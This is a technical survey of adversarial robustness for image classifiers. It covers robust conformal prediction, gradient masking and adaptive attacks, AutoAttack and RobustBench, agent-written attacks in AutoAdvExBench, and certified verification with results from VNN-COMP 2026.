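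The simplest case is a score that changes no faster than its input. An attacker who moves the input by 0.05 can move the score by at most 0.05, so the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Suppose the model's confidence is 45% for cat, 28% for dog and 26% for fox. The ordinary set contains only cat, while the wider set contains all three.

Widening the prediction set also helps an attacker who wants to add wrong labels. A wrong label that scores 0.80 on the clean input is well outside the ordinary set, but an attack can lower its score to 0.75 and bring it into the wider set.

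An ordinary network's scores can change much faster than its input, and nobody knows the exact limit. Gendler and colleagues used randomised smoothing to get a score with a known limit. They averaged the original score over noisy copies of the input and applied $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average. On this scale, a change of length $\delta$ in the input moves the score by at most $\delta/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, a threshold of 0.70 on the original scale becomes 0.85, so an average confidence of 15% is enough to put a label in the set.

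Their algorithm estimated the average from a limited number of noisy copies without allowing for the estimation error, so the proof did not cover the method as used in practice. Yan, Romano and Weng corrected this in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024). But the correction made the sets larger again, and Jeary and colleagues report in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the corrected version often returned every label. Their method replaces smoothing with software that calculates bounds on a network's output, but this software works only for fairly small networks.

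### Three cheaper methods

Three methods from 2025 make robust sets more practical. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) constrains the network's weights so that its output cannot change faster than its input. A limit on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz bound. The method then converts the output into a score using an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is $1/(4T)$, where $T$ is an adjustable setting. An input change of length $\varepsilon$ can therefore move the score by at most $\varepsilon/(4T)$, and $T = 0.25$ gives the simple case above. The method needs no noisy copies, but it requires a specially built network.

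Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, still use smoothing but record only whether the model's confidence in the label reaches a cut-off on each noisy copy. They choose the cut-off so that requiring 60% of the copies to pass gives 90% coverage on clean data. To allow for an attack, they use the smoothing formula to lower the required share, for example from 60% to 40% when $\sigma = 0.5$ and the attack changes the input by 0.25. The same calculation applies to every input, whereas earlier smoothing methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test example. Estimating a share of yes-or-no results also takes fewer copies, about 150 per CIFAR10 image instead of 2,000.

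Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a single noisy copy of each calibration example and each new input. They then follow the ordinary procedure but aim for higher coverage than they need. With the same noise and the same size of attack, a defender who wants 90% aims for

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) + \frac{0.25}{0.5}\right) \approx 96.3\%$$

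With 99 calibration examples, this means taking the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th.

| Method | Network | Runs per input | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Specially built | 1 | ImageNet: 111 of 1,000 labels, for changes up to 0.02 |
| Single binary certificate | Any | About 150 | CIFAR10: 3.8 of 10 labels, for changes up to 0.25 |
| One noisy sample | Any | 1 | CIFAR10: 3.7 of 10 labels; ImageNet: 34 of 1,000 labels, both for changes up to 0.25 |

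All three are large improvements. Massena and colleagues ran an older smoothing method on ImageNet with 1,024 noisy copies of each image. It returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, while their own method took 0.012 seconds. Zargarbashi and colleagues, using a large image model, processed 1,000 ImageNet photographs in 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each, and in 71 minutes with 128 copies of each.

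The one-sample method looks best on ImageNet, where its sets were less than a third the size of those from the Lipschitz-bounded network, even though it allowed for changes more than ten times as large. However, the comparison used different networks, and the one-sample guarantee is weaker.

The one-sample method also breaks down sooner as the attack grows. On CIFAR10, its average set contained 5.3 labels for changes up to 0.5 and all ten for changes up to 0.75, while the binary certificate with 150 copies averaged about 4.6 and 5.9. This is partly because the experiment used only about 205 calibration images. For changes up to 0.75, the one-sample method has to aim for 99.7% coverage, which would require a cutoff ranked above the largest of the calibration scores. No such score exists, so the set has to contain every label. A larger calibration set might have prevented this.

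### Average coverage and protection for each input

With the Lipschitz and binary methods, if the ordinary set for a clean input contains the true label, the wider set still contains it after any allowed change to the input, apart from a small allowance for sampling error in the binary method. The one-sample method guarantees only that coverage stays above 90% on average over inputs and noise.

The difference matters because a set computed from a single noisy copy is partly random. Suppose the set contains the true label with 99% probability for half of the inputs and 93.6% for the other half, an average of 96.3%. An attack of size 0.25 can lower these probabilities to 96.6% and 84.7%. The average is still 90.6%, but the second half loses much more than the first. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that such differences between inputs cannot push the average below 90%.

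This proof requires fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict, because an attacker who knew the noise could choose a change that worked against it. The defender can publish everything except the sampled noise, as with the randomised classifiers of Geary and Gouk.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, make the same trade for certificates on single labels. A test approves or rejects each input, and the guarantee limits how often, on average, the test approves an input whose label an attack has changed. On ImageNet, for changes up to 0.14, the test approved 56% of images after one run of the network, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% but needed 1,950 runs. Choosing the label took another 50 runs in both cases.

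### Attacks that enlarge the sets

An attacker can make prediction sets useless without removing the true label from any of them. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose. It searches for the change that maximises

$$\sum_{k} s\!\left(\frac{f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)}{T}\right)$$

where $f_k$ is the network's output for label $k$, $y$ is the true label, and $s$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sum is roughly the number of labels that the network rates above the true one. Any set that contains the true label must contain those labels too, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's threshold or error rate.

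Bao and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. They attacked the calibration images the same way as the test images, so coverage stayed near 90%. Against a network trained with TRADES, the attack raised the average set size from 1.5 to 4.0 labels on CIFAR-10 and from 8.8 to 32.3 on CIFAR-100. An ordinary 40-step attack enlarged the sets almost as much, so attackers don't need a special method.

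Training against the new attack helped on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. The largest average set size across all the attacks tested was 3.2 labels, compared with 4.0 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it was 33.9 labels, slightly worse than 32.3 for TRADES.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

A defender can protect the prediction sets by attacking the calibration examples in exactly the way the attacker will attack new inputs. All the scores are then exchangeable again, so the ordinary threshold works. Qian and Xing examine what happens when the defender misjudges the attack's strength in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025).

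Calibrating with stronger attacks raises the threshold, and so raises coverage. Qian and Xing calibrated with changes of 8 and 16 out of 255, then varied the attack strength on test images. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of strengths around the one used for calibration. Adversarially trained networks also produced much smaller sets than ordinary ones.

These results are useful to a defender who knows roughly what attack to expect, but they are not a worst-case guarantee. The calibration and test attacks both used a single gradient step, so a multi-step attack of the same size could push coverage below the range that Qian and Xing measured.

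### Limits of the guarantee

The proven methods have the opposite problem: they cover every attack algorithm, but only for very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.02 allows an attacker to change a single colour value in the image by 5 steps out of 255, leaving the rest unchanged. Qian and Xing found in early trials that the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues lost coverage on CIFAR-100 when the attacker could change every colour value by 8 steps. This attack can move the image by a distance of 1.74, more than twice the largest change in the CIFAR10 comparison above.

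Even without an attack, 90% coverage is an average over inputs. Coverage could be 95% on the easiest four fifths of inputs and 70% on the hardest fifth. The proofs assume that the attacker starts from a typical clean input, but a fraudster can choose which transactions to submit. A fraudster who submitted only transactions from the hardest fifth would reduce coverage to 70% without altering any of them.

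The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage from any one set is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. A defender can correct for this by raising the threshold further. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which applies the widened threshold of Gendler and colleagues to robot control, uses one such correction. With 1,000 calibration examples, it sets the threshold at the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st, so the defender can be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%. With only 99 examples, this correction cannot give that assurance.

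The hardest objection to answer is that very large sets can satisfy the guarantee. A program that ignored its input and returned every label 90% of the time and no labels otherwise would have 90% coverage under any attack. A method with a smaller average set size can also be less useful. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a method that returns one label for half of the inputs and all 1,000 for the rest with one that always returns 100. The second has a much smaller average, but its sets are never useful. They therefore also report how many sets are small. On ImageNet, 29% of their sets had five labels or fewer for changes up to 0.25, and 16% did for changes up to 0.5.

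### Whether a wide set is worth having

A defender can keep the ordinary small sets and calculate how much coverage an attack could remove. In the simple case above, with a threshold of 0.70, an attack of size 0.05 cannot remove a true label that scores 0.65 or less. The share of such labels in a separate sample estimates the worst-case coverage. Massena and colleagues turn this estimate into a bound that holds for all attack sizes at once, so the defender does not have to choose a size in advance. They also found a mistake in an earlier bound by Gendler and colleagues, which reused the calibration data to estimate worst-case coverage.

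In some applications, the defender can avoid widening the sets by scoring only features that the attacker cannot affect. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) does this for computer network traffic. If an attack leaves those features unchanged, the score stays the same. But those features may be less informative about the traffic, which would also make the sets larger. The defence also fails if the attacker controls more than the defender assumed.

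Better models also produce smaller sets, and the one-sample method makes large models practical to use. But whether a valid but wide set is more useful than a confidence score without a guarantee still depends on the decision. A doctor may benefit from a set of five possible diagnoses out of ten if it rules out a dangerous disease. The hospital would have to calibrate separately on patients who have that disease, because overall coverage could be 90% even if the sets always missed it. A prediction set is much less useful to a lender who sets interest rates. With only two labels, "will repay" and "will default", a wide set contains both and gives the lender no basis for setting a rate, whereas a confidence score can still rank applicants as long as few of them manipulate it.

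Cresswell and colleagues (2024), whom Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite, found that prediction sets helped people decide faster and more accurately. A similar experiment with attacked inputs would address the question directly. Researchers could give some doctors robust sets and others ordinary confidence scores for the same attacked images, then compare the two groups' diagnoses and how often they asked for another test.

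## Testing robustness by attack

CCAT looked much more robust than ordinary adversarial training until other researchers designed stronger attacks. The same has happened to many defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

The usual remedy is to judge a model by the strongest attack anyone can mount against it. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that if the attacker has to choose an attack first, the defender can train on it and usually wins. In practice, a company releases its model first and attackers then study it, which makes defense much harder. A test that uses only attacks the designer already knew about therefore measures the easier problem.

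Goodfellow adds that an attacker can find one input the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly. If a model has a robust accuracy of 70%, an attacker who can choose the input will use one from the other 30%, so the share of real attacks that fail can be below 70%.

### What a failed attack shows

Suppose an attack produces errors on 300 of 1,000 test inputs. The model's robust accuracy on the test set is then at most 70%, and no later experiment can raise that limit. The attack's failure on the other 700 inputs doesn't prove that the model is robust on them, because the attack may have missed an allowed change that would fool the model.

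Results from different attacks combine input by input. If $E_j$ is the set of inputs on which attack $j$ produces an error, and there are $N$ inputs in all, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_k|}{N}$$

A second attack that succeeds on only 250 inputs lowers the limit to 65% if 50 of them are new.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small example in the instructions for its ranking. The example network classifies 46 of 50 unchanged CIFAR10 images correctly. Under projected gradient descent, it gets 29 right. An improved version of that attack reduces this to 27, and switching to a different loss function reduces it to 26. Someone who stopped after the first attack would have reported 58% accuracy under attack instead of 52%.

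### How a defence can hide its weakness

An attack can also fail because the defence leaves it no useful gradient to follow, even though small changes to the input would still cause errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose its score is the input $x$, and it labels the input positive when the score is above zero. An attacker who starts at $x = 0.35$ and can change $x$ by up to 0.5 finds that the score falls as $x$ decreases, follows this slope to −0.15 and flips the label.

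Now suppose the defender rounds each input down to the nearest tenth before scoring it. The score then changes in steps instead of smoothly. At 0.35 the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack makes no progress however long it runs. But the label now flips as soon as $x$ drops below 0.1, a change of just over 0.25, compared with 0.35 before. Rounding has made the model less robust, even though the failed attack makes it look perfectly robust.

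The attacker has two easy ways around this, and the first is to guess. A quarter of the allowed range lies below 0.1, so ten random guesses have a 94% chance of finding an error, although guessing is much less effective with thousands of features. The second is to calculate the score with the staircase but take the slope from the ramp. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this method for neural networks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and named it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

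They found two other ways defences hide gradients. Some alter the input or the network at random, so a gradient from one draw is misleading and the attacker has to average over many. Others pass the input through a network repeatedly, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can sometimes avoid this by searching only among inputs that the repeated process leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking:

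- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.

The last sign proves that the attack is faulty, because an attacker who can change the image without limit could replace it entirely. Every gradient-masking defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of these signs. *Auto-ART* compares white-box and black-box attacks in its automated screening, with a threshold of 15 percentage points.

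### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially, cutting its accuracy to 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that the designers of four of the broken defences had proposed adding.

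The attacks did not invalidate the claims for the other two defences. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack, and a variant of it had 15% accuracy against changes about half as large.

In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines called *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked researchers to specify the threat model exactly, release their code and trained models, and check that larger changes to the input caused more errors. Above all, they asked for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence.

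1. Work out which part of the defence stops existing attacks.
2. Write one loss function for the whole defence, including any detector, that is low only when the attack succeeds.
3. Replace any part that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, and average over any randomness.
4. Run the attack with no limit on the change. If some inputs survive, the attack is faulty, so go back to step 1.
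5. Restore the limit and count the errors.

By the next year, many designers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried such attacks, and broke them all. They chose the defences for teaching purposes, so this result does not estimate how often defences fail. The 2018 count is more suitable for that purpose because it covers every defence of one kind at one conference.

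Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to its defence. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini wrote that the work took the four of them two months. Even if they did nothing else, that is less than three weeks of one person's time per defence.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Three weeks per defence is too slow for a field with thousands of papers. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without adjusting settings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists them:

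- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size and the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same search with a different loss.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square, the query attack from earlier, needs no gradient, so gradient masking does not stop it.

The second loss deals with a simple kind of gradient masking. Suppose a network's three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the defender multiplies all its scores by 100. No label changes, but the network's confidence becomes so close to 100% that a computer may round the gradient of the usual loss to zero. APGD-DLR instead tries to lower

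$$\frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the true label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label has the highest score, this ratio is 0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack based on a different formulation of the problem, matched AutoAttack's performance.

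RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but accepts only defences that suit a fixed test. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the main ways of hiding a gradient that Athalye and colleagues found. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break the rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for those with proofs of robustness, such as randomised smoothing. An excluded defence could still be robust, but someone would have to design an adaptive attack to find out.

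In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR10 network classifies 73.71% of images correctly when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network dates from 2024 and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4, the best model in RobustBench's published table scores 59.68%. That model was first described in December 2023.

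The ImageNet table is incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench models with ordinary ones and found that the ten most robust CIFAR10 models were on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the gap was 13.06 points. Which kind of model is better to use depends on how often attacks occur. The leading robust CIFAR10 model classifies 93.68% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust one makes fewer errors overall once more than about 7% of inputs are attacked.

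### When the test becomes the target

Testing against a fixed set of attacks encourages designers to build defences that beat only those attacks. This can happen without intent to cheat. If researchers try enough ideas, some will happen to make AutoAttack fail, and those will rise to the top of the ranking.

One example from the leaderboard is MeanSparse, an operation that designers can add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features around their average. It appeared to improve several leading models. Then someone attacked it with BPDA, the method that gets past the staircase. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-100 result comes from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset.

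| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, the apparent gain became a loss. The same happened with a defence that added a component called a neural ODE to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The combined network had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% when the test also included attacks prepared on the original network.

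RobustBench anticipates the problem by inviting outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and it ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each. But in July 2026, Bunzel still named the first MeanSparse network in the table as the most robust CIFAR10 model, using its AutoAttack score of 75.28% rather than this lowest figure.

Proponents of fixed tests reply that AutoAttack sets a minimum standard, and the leaderboard results also support this view. Four of the leaderboard's CIFAR10 defences, two of them from major conferences, score below 1.5% under AutoAttack, so a routine test is enough to rule them out.

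AutoAttack also seems accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. For eleven of the CIFAR10 entries, the original researchers had added another attack to AutoAttack, which lowered the score by at most 0.13 percentage points. The method of Mądry and colleagues also remains nearly as robust as they reported, with its entry scoring 44.04%, compared with the 45.8% they measured with a simpler attack in 2017.

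A robustness score from a fixed test is fairly trustworthy when a model's only defence is adversarial training. If the designer has added a component that changes how gradients flow, a high score is mainly a reason to try an adaptive attack.

### The same attack in different software

Even a well-designed attack can give a misleading result if it is poorly coded. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Each attack gets the same budget of forward passes, which compute the network's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. AttackBench keeps the best change to the input that each attack finds within the budget, even if the attack later moves away from it.

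To score an attack, AttackBench plots a network's accuracy under that attack against the size of the allowed change, and adds a second curve for the best result that any of the attacks achieved at each size. If the attacks together lower accuracy to 40% at some size and one attack alone lowers it only to 55%, the 15-point gap counts against that attack. The attack's optimality on that network is the area between the two curves, rescaled so that no gap gives a score of 100%. The attack's overall score is its average optimality across networks.

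APGD, the search method behind two of AutoAttack's four attacks, was among the best, but its CIFAR10 score was 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A researcher who used the weaker version could follow the guidelines carefully and still overestimate how robust a defence is.

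The scores are relative to the best attack in the collection, so even an attack that scored 100% might not have found the smallest harmful change, since all 102 attacks could miss the same weakness.

### Attacks written by language models

If adaptive attacks need an expert's judgement, an AI agent might supply some of it. Carlini and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and must write a program that produces images the defence misclassifies. This is easy to score, since anyone can run the defence on the images and count the errors.

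The benchmark has 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. A different model achieved the best result on the real defences, breaking 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Giving the models a published paper that explained how to break the defence made no significant difference.

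These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The gap between the two sets of defences is still informative. The course defences came from the same research literature but had cleaner code, so much of the difficulty was in working with untidy research software.

People also struggle to get published defences running. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers that had public code, but got the defences from only 46 running. Many of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. If nobody can run a defence, it may go unbroken for years even if it isn't robust.

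### How much failed effort should count

Everyone accepts that a failed attack is not a proof. The disagreement is over how much it should raise our confidence in a defence, which depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one. If $r$ is the probability before testing that a defence is sound, and $d$ is the chance that the testers would break an unsound one, then after they fail the probability is

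$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)(1-d)}$$

In 2018, two of nine defences survived attack, so we might start with a probability of $r = 0.22$ that a new defence is sound. If testers then fail to break it, that probability rises to 74% if they would break 90% of unsound defences, but only to 26% if they would break 20%.

Researchers rarely know $d$, and the usual measures of effort are poor substitutes for it. Computing time is easy to record, but a stronger attack can use much less of it. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that beat AutoAttack in 95 of 105 comparisons with about 1/38 as many forward passes. On the staircase, a gradient attack could run for a year without yielding any information. Hours of expert work would be more informative, but papers seldom report them, and the expert's skill matters at least as much.

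A more direct approach is to measure how well testers find weaknesses. A journal could give them a mixture of new defences and older ones with known weaknesses, without telling them which were which, and record how many of the known weaknesses they found. Automated agents make this more practical, because anyone can run the same agent on the same defences and get a comparable success rate. That rate would overestimate the agent's success on new defences if the published attacks were in its training data, or if new defences failed in less familiar ways.

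For a few networks, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits how many errors the attacks could have missed. One small network on the CIFAR10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The true figure lies between the two, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.4% of the images. That is an excellent result for AutoAttack, but the designers trained this network to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly. The leaderboard lists no proven figure for any network near the top.

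## Proving robustness

For the inputs it covers, a proof ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks that break them, because no later attack within the perturbation set can succeed. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue for proof because a model that passes current tests may still fail against a stronger attack. The argument is strongest where failures can kill people. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers from aviation, rail and car companies describe trusting a system as accepting "to place one's life in the hand of the system".

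The argument against is that the models we can prove things about are usually less accurate, and the proofs cover only small changes.

### Bounding a network's output

Most of the networks in this work use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network has two of them,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

and gives the positive label when the score $h_1 - h_2$ is above zero. The input $(1, 0.5)$ scores $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. If the attacker can move each feature by up to 0.4, $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

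Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time.

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and so does $h_1$.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.3.
3. The score lies between $0.7 - 1.3 = -0.6$ and $2.3 - 0 = 2.3$.

The range includes negative scores, so IBP can't prove robustness here, even though the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.2. IBP combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, but the attacker can't produce both at once, because one needs $x_1 = 0.6$ and the other needs $x_1 = 1.4$.

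Linear bounds avoid much of this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Here $h_1$ is always positive, so it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The graph of $h_2$ has a bend at zero, but a straight line joining the ends of its range lies above it:

$$h_2 \le 0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3)$$

The score is therefore at least $0.1875x_1 + 1.8125x_2 - 0.24375$. This bound is lowest at $(0.6, 0.1)$, where it equals 0.05, so the score stays above zero and the label cannot change.

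If the attacker can move each feature by 0.45, the same calculation gives −0.1 and the proof fails. A branching search can still prove robustness by treating the two sides of the bend separately. When $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, the score is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. When it is negative, $h_2$ is zero and the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.6. The score is positive in both cases, so the label cannot change. In this example, IBP proves robustness for changes up to 0.25, linear bounds up to about 0.42, and branching up to 0.5, where the label can flip.

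Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. Each neuron that could be on either side of the bend in its activation function doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give about a billion. Verifiers skip most of these by computing linear bounds for each case and splitting only the cases that remain undecided. Even so, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

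### Combining proofs with attacks

Suppose a verifier certifies the correct label on 55% of test inputs, and attacks produce errors on 30%. The remaining 15% are undecided, so the true robust accuracy on the test set is between 55% and 70%. A better verifier can raise the lower bound, and a better attack can reduce the upper bound.

This range can be so wide that it is unclear which of two models is more robust. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for two CIFAR10 networks of different widths, with changes of up to 2 out of 255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified 66.0% of images for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For the wider one, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. If it proved or disproved robustness for all the remaining images,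 the narrower network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider one's is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified score.

### Certified accuracy today

Verifiers can prove little about most adversarially trained networks. De Palma tried 500 images from each of several datasets. On CIFAR10, the verifier certified 1.2% of the images for changes of up to 2 out of 255, and none for changes of up to 8. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, it certified 17.4% for changes of up to 1.

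Certified training makes proofs easier by including the bounds in the training loss. A common version minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an attacked input, $\ell_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst loss that the IBP ranges allow, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Surprisingly, loose IBP bounds work better in training than tighter linear ones, probably because the tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

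In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained the same seven-layer design with adversarial training and with certified training. Their certified networks also learned from the predictions of the adversarially trained ones. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Data and largest change | Adversarial training: clean | Under attack | Certified training: clean | Under attack | Certified |
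|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

Certified training barely lowers accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, when the attacker can make larger changes to the images, it lowers accuracy by 20 points on clean images but by only about 5 points under attack.

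The gap is much wider between the best models of each kind. On CIFAR10, with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255, the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, from SortNet, a specialised design. The leading RobustBench network scores 73.7% under attack. Most of this difference seems to come from the leading network's size and its 300 million extra training images, since the small seven-layer design reaches only 42.0% under attack even without certified training.

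Progress on larger images is slower. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified 14.1% for changes of up to 1 out of 255. The best tested model mentioned earlier scored 71.0% on ImageNet under changes four times as large.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP gives each verifier a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in the 2025 competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

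The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching on a graphics processor. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 in the main track and solved 94% of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,279. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. PyRAT was third with 1,814. SuperSimple, a baseline that tries an attack and then linear bounds but never branches, solved 46%.

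| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because some of its problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The last row better shows how hard it is to verify modern designs. Its transformers have only two or three layers, and pixel values can change by at most 1 out of 255, yet the best-ranked verifier left more than a third of the problems unsolved. The shares of problems solved are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the easy problems.

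Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one answer marked wrong, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks. It may have found a better method, but it also had ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

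### Whether the accuracy cost is permanent

Some of the accuracy lost to certified training comes from poor tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that researchers usually report one setting for each method, although every method offers a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They searched the whole range automatically and found that older methods often beat their published results on both measures. Recent methods have therefore improved on older ones by less than their papers suggest.

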